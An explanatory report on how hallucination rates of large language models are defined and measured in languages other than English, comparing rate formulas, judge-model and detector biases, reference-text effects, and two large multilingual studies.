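# Hallucination rates of large language models across languages, and the effect of language-specific tuning

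## What hallucination and language-specific tuning mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. Its output is nearly always fluent but sometimes wrong. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or when the text the model was given to work from does not support it. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers, or of smaller units such as claims, that are hallucinated.

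Most tests of hallucination use English, as Thoresen and Smart (2026) point out in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, but people use the same models in many other languages. This raises the questions of whether a model hallucinates more in some languages than in others, and whether tuning it for a particular language, such as Chinese, changes its hallucination rate in that language. Both are hard to answer without first deciding what counts as a hallucination and what to divide the count by.

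### Factuality and faithfulness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the source of a common division between factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world, as when a model places the Eiffel Tower in London. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the text or instructions the model received. In the survey's example, a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. That would be a faithfulness error even if the mountains were the true source. Factuality hallucinations also include claims that nobody can verify, and faithfulness hallucinations include answers that contradict themselves.

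The same answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies open questions might mark it correct. The rate of one kind of hallucination is therefore a poor guide to the rate of the other, and a model could score well on factuality but badly on faithfulness in the same language.

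The term hallucination began in machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it originally meant a translation unrelated to its source. Older papers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. An extrinsic hallucination may well be true. In an example from *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text.

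Later papers changed the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls output extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) calls output intrinsic if it contradicts any reference, including general world knowledge, and extrinsic if it is merely superfluous. If a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is, with no source text, and answers London, the error is extrinsic under the first definition and intrinsic under the second. "Factuality" and "faithfulness" are better terms for comparing papers, although *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) warns that even these mean the same thing if a researcher treats the source text as the "fact".

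Bang and colleagues also argue that a false answer is not always a hallucination. They describe a model with training data ending in September 2023 that names Tokyo, not Paris, as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so they call it a factuality problem, not a hallucination. They separate the two because outdated answers can be fixed with new information, while invented ones can be prevented by making the model readier to say "I don't know." But outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. That assumption is less safe across languages, because a fact may appear in the training data in English but not in Swahili. Checking answers against real-world facts avoids this problem and also catches outdated answers, which mislead users just as invented ones do.

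### Abstention and the three rates

A model can also abstain, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer a query. The paper lists three grounds for abstaining: the question is unanswerable or too vague, the model's confidence in its answer is too low, or the request conflicts with human values, for instance by putting someone's safety at risk. A benchmark that counts all refusals together will record a safety refusal as an admission of ignorance.

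Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that "I don't know" should never count as a hallucination because, unlike a confident error, it warns the user. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two kinds by rewording the question. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording produces the correct answer, meaning the model could access the knowledge, and a confabulation if none does. Translating the question would naturally extend this test.

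A model asked a question with one short correct answer can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which grades replies on this scheme, and *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applies it in Chinese. The grader is often another language model. Studies differ in how they grade hedged replies. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. SimpleQA marks a reply wrong if it names Weghorst but adds, while admitting doubt, that van Dijk also scored. Kim and colleagues instead treat low-confidence answers as expressed uncertainty, so their hallucination count can leave out a hedged error.

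Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *w* for wrong ones and *a* for abstentions. At least three different rates then go by the name of hallucination rate:

- Wrong over all questions, *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*). *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, reports this one.
- Wrong over attempted questions, *w* / (*c* + *w*). Bang and colleagues use it for short factual questions. Wei and colleagues report its complement, the share correct among attempted questions.
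- Wrong over all questions not answered correctly, *w* / (*w* + *a*). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use this rate, with partly correct answers added to the denominator, and so does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health assistants.

Suppose that one model answers the same hundred questions in two languages.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 30 |
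| Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Abstained | 10 | 54 |
| Wrong over all questions | 20/100 = 20% | 16/100 = 16% |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 20/90 = 22% | 16/46 = 35% |
| Wrong over all questions not answered correctly | 20/30 = 67% | 16/70 = 23% |

The model gets less than half as many questions right in language B as in language A, and it abstains on more than half of the questions in B. B still looks safer on two of the three rates. It looks worse only on the rate that measures how far to trust the answers the model gives. In B, 35% of those answers are wrong, compared with 22% in A.

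Each rate can mislead on its own. A model that abstains from every question scores 0% over all questions. The rate over attempted questions leaves out abstentions, so a model can score 0% by attempting only the two easiest questions. The rate over questions not answered correctly leaves out correct answers, so a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong scores 100%. Jackson and colleagues use this last rate to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, and they report accuracy beside it.

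Another approach, suggested by Wei and colleagues, is a score in which a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *p* points. Jackson and colleagues set *p* at 1, which would give language A 50 points and language B 14. In general, A scores 70 − 20*p* and B scores 30 − 16*p*, so B scores higher only if *p* is above 10, meaning that a wrong answer counts more than ten times as much as a correct one. With a penalty that large, the model would score higher in both languages by abstaining from every question.

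### Tokens and language resources

Some studies count errors in units smaller than an answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words split up by a tokenizer. Thoresen and Smart report both the share of all tokens that are hallucinated and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token. For a single fifty-token answer with one hallucinated token, the first rate is 2% and the second is 100%.

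Token length also varies by language. Thoresen and Smart explain that tokenizers learn mostly from languages with plenty of text and break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so a sentence in a less common language tends to take more tokens. They caution that this can inflate token-level rates. The rate stays the same if every word splits into the same number of tokens, but it rises if the false words split into more tokens than the others. For example, if a ten-word answer contains one wrong name and each word is one token, the rate is 10%. If the tokenizer splits only the name, into four tokens, then four of the thirteen tokens are false and the rate is 31%.

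A high-resource language has a lot of digital text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. English has far more than any other language. W3Techs (2026), a web survey, found that 49.7% of websites are in English, 6.1% in Spanish and 6.0% in German. Common Crawl, whose copies of the web are a standard part of training data, acknowledges that its collection has always leaned towards English. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) classes German as high-resource and Bengali as low-resource, although it lists 300 million speakers for Bengali and 135 million for German.

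The labels "high-resource" and "low-resource" are imprecise. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that some papers never define "low-resource", while others define it in terms of money and history, people and digital resources, data and tools, or how much say speakers have over the technology. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) notes that a language's resource level can change, and gives Arabic as an example. *ABAQUS* (2026) replaces the two categories with a continuous index built from six kinds of resource. The amount of text probably matters most for hallucination, but a study that compares "high" with "low" usually sets its own cutoff, and Danish or Indonesian can fall on either side of it.

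### Where developers can tune a model for a language

Language-specific tuning is any training meant to improve a model in one chosen language. The earliest opportunity is pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Huang and colleagues trace a model's grammar and knowledge of the world to this stage. Developers decide how much of the text is in each language. Including more Chinese from the start is the most thorough way to build a Chinese model, but also the most expensive, because it requires training from scratch.

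Continued pretraining is the cheaper alternative. Developers take a finished base model and continue training it to predict the next token, here on new text in the chosen language. Von Rad and colleagues did this in twelve languages at once, with 235.5 million tokens, mainly from translated TED talks. The known risk is forgetting, in which training on the new text overwrites some of what the model learned earlier.

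Developers often introduce a new tokenizer at this stage. They add whole words of the chosen language to the vocabulary so that the model can process the same text in fewer tokens. The model doesn't know what the new tokens mean at first, so it needs further training before it can use them.

The remaining stages belong to post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They may then train it on preferences or rewards, where people or programs judge the model's own outputs and training makes the kinds that score better more likely. In the reward scheme used by Von Rad and colleagues, for example, the model answers the same multiple-choice question in twelve languages. It gains a point for each correct answer, plus one more if all twelve are correct. It gets nothing for choosing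 a wrong option and loses half a point for an answer outside the listed options. They call only this last kind of error a hallucination, which is a far narrower use of the word than any of the definitions above.

Post-training can change a hallucination rate without adding any knowledge. Wen and colleagues describe a method in which researchers replace a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and train on the result. Doing this in Chinese would probably lower the rate over all questions in Chinese, even if the model learned no new facts. Tuning can also raise the rate over all questions while increasing the number of correct answers. Suppose that it changes a model's results in language B from 30 correct, 16 wrong and 54 abstained to 45 correct, 20 wrong and 35 abstained. The model gives 50% more correct answers, and its rate over attempted questions falls from 35% to 31%,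 but its rate over all questions rises from 16% to 20%.

For the same reason, comparing two finished products reveals little about the effect of tuning. A model built mainly for Chinese may differ from a general model in size, age, pretraining mix and how often it declines to answer, and any of these could explain a gap between their hallucination rates. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers have to start from one base model, apply one stage of training in one language, and test the model on the same questions before and after.

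## How hallucination is measured outside English

Every hallucination rate depends on a person or program deciding which statements are false. In English, researchers have long reference articles, plentiful training data and many qualified annotators. In most other languages, they have less of all three and rely more on automated grading, which may make more mistakes in one language than in another. A measured difference between two languages can therefore come from the grader rather than the model being tested.

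Researchers mainly use four methods: grading short answers with a language model, splitting long answers into claims and checking each one, paying people to mark the false words, and training a classifier to mark them.

### Short answers and judge models

The simplest method uses questions with one short correct answer, as SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA do. A second language model, the judge, compares each reply with a reference answer and labels it correct, wrong or not attempted. Word matching would take less computation, but it would reject some correct answers because they are written differently from the reference. In Chinese, for example, Donald Trump's surname can be written as 特朗普 or 川普.

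A judge can reject a correct answer, which raises the measured hallucination rate, or accept a wrong one, which lowers it. If the judge's error rates differ between languages, the measured rates can differ even when the model is equally reliable in both. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly in both English and Bengali. If the judge's only mistakes are to reject 2% of the correct answers in English and 10% in Bengali, the measured rates are about 31% in English and 37% in Bengali. If its only mistake is to accept a fifth of the wrong answers in Bengali, the measured rates are 30% in English and 24% in Bengali.

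Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges in 25 languages. They used parallel datasets for five tasks and showed the judges only correct answers, so every rejection was a mistake. They then treated the verdicts in each language as coming from a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The average kappa was about 0.3, and agreement was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

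That average overstates the problem for measuring hallucination. On questions about short passages in eleven languages, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the correct answers, but the kappa for agreement between languages was only 0.14. A judge that accepts nearly every answer gives two languages the same verdict on about 95% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means the verdicts matched on about 96%. The few mistakes fell on different questions in different languages, which hardly changes the hallucination rate measured in each. The judges that rejected many correct answers are a bigger concern. Llama 3.3 rejected 21% on the same questions, and GPT-4o rejected 15% of correct answers to maths problems. If such rejections cluster in a few languages, they could by themselves create a sizeable gap between languages.

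The judges in this experiment had no reference answer to compare with, which made their task harder than grading short factual questions. But a test made up of correct answers cannot show whether judges are too lenient, and there is some evidence that they are. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings, cites Hada and colleagues (2024), who compared GPT-4 with human graders in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores where the humans disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A judge with that bias would make a model look more truthful in Bengali than it is.

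Researchers often don't check for either problem. In 23 of the 33 papers, they compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such comparison, and in three of them the judge graded text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá.

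Even a direct test by language can be hard to interpret. *Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) translated English answers and dialogue summaries into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish and used a language model to insert one error into each. It then showed 14 models the original and altered versions and asked whether the error was a wrong name, a wrong relation or an invented statement. GPT-4o did best, with accuracy on answers of 89% in English, 85% in Arabic and Turkish, and 81% in Hindi. Every model scored highest in English and lowest in Hindi, with a gap of 7 to 9 points on answers and 8 to 9 on summaries.

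However, agreement between the human annotators fell in the same order, from a kappa of 0.83 in English to 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. Inserting errors tended to produce bad grammar in Turkish and Hindi, and the annotators discarded those items. Some of the gap may therefore come from the test items rather than the judges. Abdaljalil and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert the errors, so its lead is also suspect.

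### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole is of little use. Yih, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, in *FActScore*, introduced a method for English in 2023 that works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into short sentences with one piece of information each.
2. A search program retrieves passages on the subject from a reference source, usually Wikipedia.
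3. A language model reads each claim beside those passages and decides whether it is true.
4. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports.

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1870 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims. Only the year is wrong, so the sentence scores 67%.

Subtracting the score from 100% gives a rough hallucination rate per claim, because a true claim counts against the model if the reference doesn't mention it. Some versions also penalise answers with fewer than ten claims, to stop a model from scoring well by writing very little. With the usual setting, an answer that consists of one correct claim drops from 100% to almost zero. Because models tend to write less in low-resource languages, this penalty can widen a gap between languages without any extra false claims.

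To use the method in other languages, researchers have to translate either the answer or the procedure. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) translate the answer into English and do the rest in English. To measure how much translation distorts the scores, they took English biographies that people had fact-checked, translated them into eight languages with GPT-4, and scored them as if a model had written them in those languages. Because the facts were the same in every language, the scores should have been the same too.

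In most languages the scores barely changed. The largest error was in Chinese, where the automated score was 4 points below the human one, while for the English originals it was 1.4 points above. Putting the same facts into Chinese therefore lowered the automated score by about 5 points. The real drop may be smaller, because the English check used only 44 biographies and individual scores varied a lot. Still, a shift of that size could hide a real difference between two models in Chinese and English, or create a false one.

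The choice of reference text matters more. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had six models write biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They scored the biographies once in English translation against English Wikipedia, and once in the original language against that language's Wikipedia.

| Language of the answer | Claims supported by English Wikipedia | Claims supported by the same language's Wikipedia |
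|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 44.4% |

Both columns show scores for the same biographies. The gap between English and the medium-resource languages is 10.5 points when the biographies are checked against English Wikipedia, and 22.5 points when they are checked against each language's own Wikipedia. Scores for Chinese and Japanese also fell further than those for the other high-resource languages when the reference changed to the local Wikipedias, so a researcher who used those might conclude that models hallucinate unusually often in Chinese.

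Thin reference articles probably explain much of this, but the grader's working language also changed. The grader was Mistral 7B, a small model, and in the original-language runs it often translated the claims into English without being instructed to. The two columns of the English row should be nearly identical, yet the grader found an average of 82 claims per biography in one run and 103 in the other, which gives some idea of the noise. Even English Wikipedia articles scored only 90–100% when Chataigner and colleagues checked them against themselves.

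Shafayat and colleagues tested the reference more directly by keeping the grading in English. For 157 people whose biographies already had human scores, they replaced the English article with a translated article from another language's Wikipedia. The errors were small for French, Spanish and German and larger for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. The errors shrank steadily as the articles got longer, which suggests that the amount of text matters more than the language. Combining the articles from several European languages brought the error close to zero.

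Most language editions of Wikipedia are small. In *FactNet* (2026), a database of facts and supporting text from Wikipedia and Wikidata that covers 316 languages, the 71 languages with the most Wikipedia articles supply 84.3% of the entries, while the 151 with the fewest supply 2.9%. *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies* (2024) also found large differences in which facts the editions include. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) conclude that limited Wikipedia coverage distorts scores in medium- and low-resource languages. Changing the source of knowledge improved their estimates in every language, but no language model used as the grader produced consistent and reliable scores across languages.

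Using English Wikipedia for every language works fairly well for internationally famous people, but it doesn't help with a local politician who has no English article.

A less visible problem is that some answers are never graded. Chataigner and colleagues discarded biographies written in the wrong language, which left few in Javanese and Malay. This is reasonable, but it means the scores for those languages cover only the cases where the models wrote in the correct language.

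### People marking the false words

Human annotation avoids the weaknesses of automated graders. The largest multilingual example is probably Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval 2025 workshop in which research teams competed on the same data. Annotators marked the hallucinated spans of text in model answers in 14 languages. The 43 teams then built systems to predict those markings and submitted 2,618 sets of predictions. The organisers found that the extent of hallucination varied between languages, but also that disagreement among the annotators was high.

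Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, measured how much annotators disagreed in the English data, which has 154 answers with about eleven sets of markings each. They compared each annotator's markings with those of the majority of the others. On average, the text marked by both was 56% of the text marked by either. A detector with 56% overlap would therefore match the majority about as well as a typical annotator does.

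The annotators often agree about the error but not about where it starts and ends. In 22% of the pairs of markings that differed, one annotator's marking contained the other's. If only the city is wrong in "She was born in Vienna in 1874", the share of words marked as false is 14% if an annotator marks "Vienna" and 43% if they mark "born in Vienna". If annotators in one language prefer longer spans, perhaps because of its grammar or their instructions, its measured hallucination rate will be higher for the same errors.

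The unit of annotation also affects a detector's score. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. They propose a score that gives full credit to any prediction inside the marked span. This helps with finding errors but can't be used to estimate a rate, because a detector would get full credit for marking a single character in each false passage.

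### Detectors that label tokens

Human annotation is expensive. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues paid $4,581 for human labels in five languages, while labelled test passages from GPT-4 cost about $77 per language. They wanted to estimate hallucination rates in 30 languages, so they trained a detector. (Thoresen and Smart also use detectors, for answers based on a supplied text.)

For training they used FAVA, an English dataset of about 30,000 passages with inserted and labelled errors. They translated it into all 30 languages with NLLB, a machine translation model, and carried the labels over to the translated tokens. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to label each token of an answer as hallucinated or not, given a Wikipedia text. A single detector trained on all 30 languages did better than separate detectors for each language. In Chinese, for example, it scored 58.7 on human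 labels, compared with 55.1 for a detector trained only on Chinese.

To test the detector on passages with known errors, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues collected 300 questions. GPT-4 answered each one in all 30 languages and then inserted six types of error into the answers, such as wrong names, invented events and unverifiable claims. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also hired people to mark the errors without seeing where GPT-4 had put them.

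Precision is the share of the detector's flagged tokens that are actually hallucinated. Recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The last two columns below show precision divided by recall, calculated from the published figures.

| Language | F1, GPT-4 labels | F1, human labels | Precision ÷ recall, GPT-4 labels | Precision ÷ recall, human labels |
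|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 1.07 | 1.19 |

The detector is much better at finding errors GPT-4 labelled than errors people labelled, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 also produced the errors in the training data. Chinese has the lowest score of the five languages on both sets of labels. On the human labels, 71% of the Chinese tokens the detector flagged were hallucinated, and it found 54% of the hallucinated tokens.

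Even the scores on human labels may be too high, because those labels are not independent of GPT-4. To join the study, annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels on ten trial passages. When five people marked the same passage, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues kept the markings that agreed most with GPT-4's. The errors were also not always realistic. Annotators thought 47% of them were unlikely to fool a reader, so a detector may well miss more of the errors that models make on their own.

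### From flagged tokens to a hallucination rate

A detector that misses half the errors can still give a reasonable estimate of how many there are, if researchers know how often it is wrong. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use this formula:

rate = (*P* × *H*) / (*R* × *N*)

*H* is the number of tokens the detector flagged, *N* is the total number of tokens in the answers, and *P* and *R* are the detector's precision and recall. Multiplying *H* by *P* removes the false alarms, and dividing by *R* adds back the errors the detector missed. If the detector flags 8,000 of 100,000 tokens in Chinese, about 5,700 of those flags are right, given the precision measured from human labels. Recall from the same labels is 54%, so the answers contain about 10,500 hallucinated tokens, a rate of 10.5%.

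Researchers applied the formula to eleven small open models, which answered 51,133 questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no relation between the hallucination rate in a language and that language's resources. In 25 of the languages, precision and recall came only from GPT-4's labels. To justify relying on those labels, the researchers used both kinds of label to estimate rates for three models in the other five languages. The two sets of 15 estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

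This is weaker support than it seems. Both sets of estimates start from the same counts of flagged tokens and differ only in the ratio of precision to recall. Within one language, that ratio is the same for all three models, so the two estimates must rise and fall together. A correlation can also be high when the estimated differences between languages are wrong. If the detector flags 8% of tokens in both Chinese and German, the estimates are 9.7% for Chinese and 8.4% for German with GPT-4's labels, and 10.5% and 6.3% with human labels. The Chinese rate is therefore 16% higher than the German rate with GPT-4's labels and 67% higher with human labels.

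In the extreme case of Hebrew, the detector found only 33% of the errors in the test passages, so the formula multiplies the share of flagged tokens by 2.5. Hebrew's estimated rate is 16.8%, the highest of all 30 languages, although the detector must have flagged only about 7% of its tokens. The correction may be right, but there are no human labels in Hebrew to check it against.

Another problem with the formula is that precision depends on how common errors are. The calculation below was done for this report and is not from the paper. It assumes a detector that flags 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones in two texts of 1,000 tokens each.

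| | 30% of tokens hallucinated | 5% of tokens hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated tokens flagged | 210 of 300 | 35 of 50 |
| Sound tokens flagged | 35 of 700 | 47.5 of 950 |
| Precision | 210/245 = 0.86 | 35/82.5 = 0.42 |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second text its false alarms outnumber the real errors it finds. If researchers measure precision on a text like the first and use it for a text like the second, the formula gives (0.86 × 82.5) / (0.7 × 1,000), or about 10%, when the true rate is 5%. Using the correct precision of 0.42 would give the right answer, but finding it requires human labels on the answers being studied.

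Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured precision on passages that they had deliberately filled with errors using GPT-4. Human annotators marked nearly four errors per passage. Ordinary answers probably contain fewer, in which case the published rates are too high. The paper does not give the share of hallucinated tokens in the test passages, so the size of the overestimate is hard to determine.

The bias distorts comparisons between languages because it is larger where errors are rarer. Suppose the true rates in two languages are 5% and 10%. The same detector, with its precision fixed at 0.86, would put them at about 10% and 14%, so a twofold difference would look like a 1.4-fold one. This could be one reason the study found no relation between hallucination rates and language resources, though it would not hide a strong relation by itself.

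Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their usual correction avoids precision and uses the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound tokens that the detector flags:

rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the second text above, this gives (8.25% − 5%) / (70% − 5%) = 5%, the true rate. The calculation still assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for real answers as for the test passages. Belikova and Rykov argue more generally that a detector's score depends on both the detector and its test set, and may not hold for other text.

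### Choosing the questions and the unit

Parallel questions, which are the same in every language, keep the subject and difficulty constant, but the comparison is fair only if the subjects suit all the languages. Chataigner and colleagues chose people who had a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages they tested, and the resulting list leans heavily towards American citizens and English speakers. A model could do well on such a list and still invent facts about Kenyan politicians when it writes in Swahili.

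Parallel questions also need translation. If the translation changes the meaning of 4% of the questions and the model correctly answers what it was asked, the grader will mark those answers wrong, raising the measured hallucination rate by up to 4 percentage points. Machine translation tends to be weakest in low-resource languages, so translation errors usually make a model look worse in the languages where researchers already expect it to do badly. Native speakers can help by checking the translations. Shafayat and colleagues had them verify the translated prompts and a sample of the transliterated names, and Abdaljalil and colleagues had them remove mistranslated items.

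Questions written separately for each language avoid translation and can cover local subjects, but they may differ in difficulty. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew their questions from articles in each language's own Wikipedia. They kept only articles with at least 2,000 characters, a sufficient edit history and no warning labels, which left 999 articles in Hebrew but only 186 in Hindi. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass such a filter may cover unusually well-known subjects, which would be easier for a model. That might partly explain why Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has about 18,000 articles, had the lowest estimated hallucination rate of the 30 languages. Separately written questions are better for measuring how often users of a language meet false answers, but testing whether the language itself causes them is better done with parallel questions.

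Rates per token depend on how finely the tokenizer splits the false words. Counting characters removes the tokenizer's influence, although long names still count more than short ones. Counting claims removes both effects, but the result then depends on how a language model splits the answer into claims.

Many of these problems matter less when comparing one model before and after tuning, because the questions, reference articles and grader stay the same. A judge that is too strict in Chinese will be about equally strict with both sets of answers. The errors stop cancelling out if tuning changes the form of the answers. A tuned model may write longer biographies with more obscure details that Chinese Wikipedia doesn't mention, and its score would fall even if every detail were true. If the tuned model also has a new Chinese tokenizer, and researchers count the model's own tokens, its measured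 hallucination rate can change even if the answers don't.

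## Rates by language when models answer from memory

A model answers from memory when it has no document or search tool, so every fact in its answer has to come from training. Researchers call this closed-book question answering. In the two largest studies of it outside English, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no relation between hallucination rates and language resources, while Chataigner and colleagues found models much less accurate in low-resource languages.

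A model's error rate on Swahili questions depends on both their subject and the language. A question about a small Kenyan football club may be hard in any language, because few texts mention the club. A question about Albert Einstein is easy in English but could be harder in Swahili.

### Two large studies with opposite results

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues collected 25,685 Wikipedia articles in 30 languages and had GPT-4 write questions about the opening of each, usually two per article. In a manual check in five languages, the articles contained the answers to 98% of the questions. Eleven small open models, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered the questions.

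Averaged over the 30 languages, the models hallucinated between 7% and 12% of their tokens. Google's two Gemma 2 models had the lowest rates, and Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had the highest. Across languages, the rate ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi to 16.8% in Hebrew. It was unrelated to either measure of a language's resources, its share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. The models wrote longer answers in languages with more resources, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the share was no higher. The version that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 has the same conclusions.

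The difference between Sindhi and Hebrew comes largely from the correction for the detector's mistakes. Hebrew's rate is about 1.4 times Sindhi's before the correction and 2.9 times after it.

Chataigner and colleagues had six models write biographies, using a small and a large version each of Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen 2. The largest had 72 billion parameters. When checked against English Wikipedia, 72% of the models' claims were accurate in English and 48% in low-resource languages. The biographies also got shorter, which affects how to interpret these percentages. The last two columns below are approximate because they multiply the published averages.

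| Language of the answer | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 59 | 23 |
| High-resource | 73 | 51 | 22 |
| Medium-resource | 59 | 36 | 23 |
| Low-resource | 34 | 16 | 18 |

A biography in a low-resource language had slightly fewer unsupported claims than one in English, but only about a quarter as many supported ones. The hallucination rate per claim was higher in the low-resource languages mainly because the models gave less correct information.

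Accuracy also varied more in low-resource languages. The standard deviation of the scores was 10 points in English and 23 points in the low-resource group, so the group's average of 48% includes some biographies that were mostly right and others that were mostly wrong. Rewording the request also changed the scores for the same person more in these languages.

The researchers also wrote the request in English and asked for the answer in the other language. Accuracy rose from 48% to 57% in low-resource languages and from 61% to 65% in medium-resource ones, but by only 1 point in high-resource ones. This suggests some of the gap comes from the language of the question, not just the language of the answer. The two sets of answers aren't quite comparable, though, because the models replied in the wrong language more often when the request was in English, and the researchers discarded those replies.

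### Why the results differ

The studies cover different languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues left out several low-resource languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Tamil, because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too poorly to produce test data. They also left out English. Chataigner and colleagues put Bengali, Malay, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese in their lowest group, and only Malay is among the 30 languages that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested. Accuracy in the biographies fell by 8 points between the high- and medium-resource languages and by another 14 between the medium- and low-resource ones, so leaving out most of the lowest group could hide the larger drop. But the 30 languages include some with little text, such as Sindhi, Urdu and Basque, so the choice of languages can't be the whole explanation.

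The choice of questions probably matters more. Taking questions from each language's own Wikipedia makes low-resource languages look better than they would on questions about the wider world, because if a subject has an article in a language, such as Sindhi, the training data is more likely to include the relevant facts in that language. The biographies could make low-resource languages look worse than they would on questions about local subjects, because most of the people are American or speak English, and the training data probably contains much more about them in English than in Swahili.

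The two studies also use different units, tokens in the first and claims in the second. One false token can make a whole claim false, which helps explain why the first study's rates are around 10% while 28% to 52% of the claims in the second are unsupported. The difference in units doesn't explain why only the second study found a trend.

Differences in how the studies treated poor answers might explain some of that. Chataigner and colleagues removed answers with fewer than 20 distinct words, which catches endless repetition. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues examined 60 German and Arabic answers from one model, Aya 23, and found repeated words or sentences in 10% and "I don't know" in 5%. Such answers can lower the hallucination rate per token without making the model more truthful.

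For example, suppose a model writes ten answers. Nine have 200 tokens each, of which 10% are hallucinated. In the tenth, the model repeats a true sentence until it reaches the study's limit of 1,024 tokens. The ten answers contain 180 hallucinated tokens out of 2,824, so the rate is 6.4% instead of 10%. If the repeated sentence were false, the rate would rise instead. A language in which models often repeat themselves like this could have a misleadingly high or low rate.

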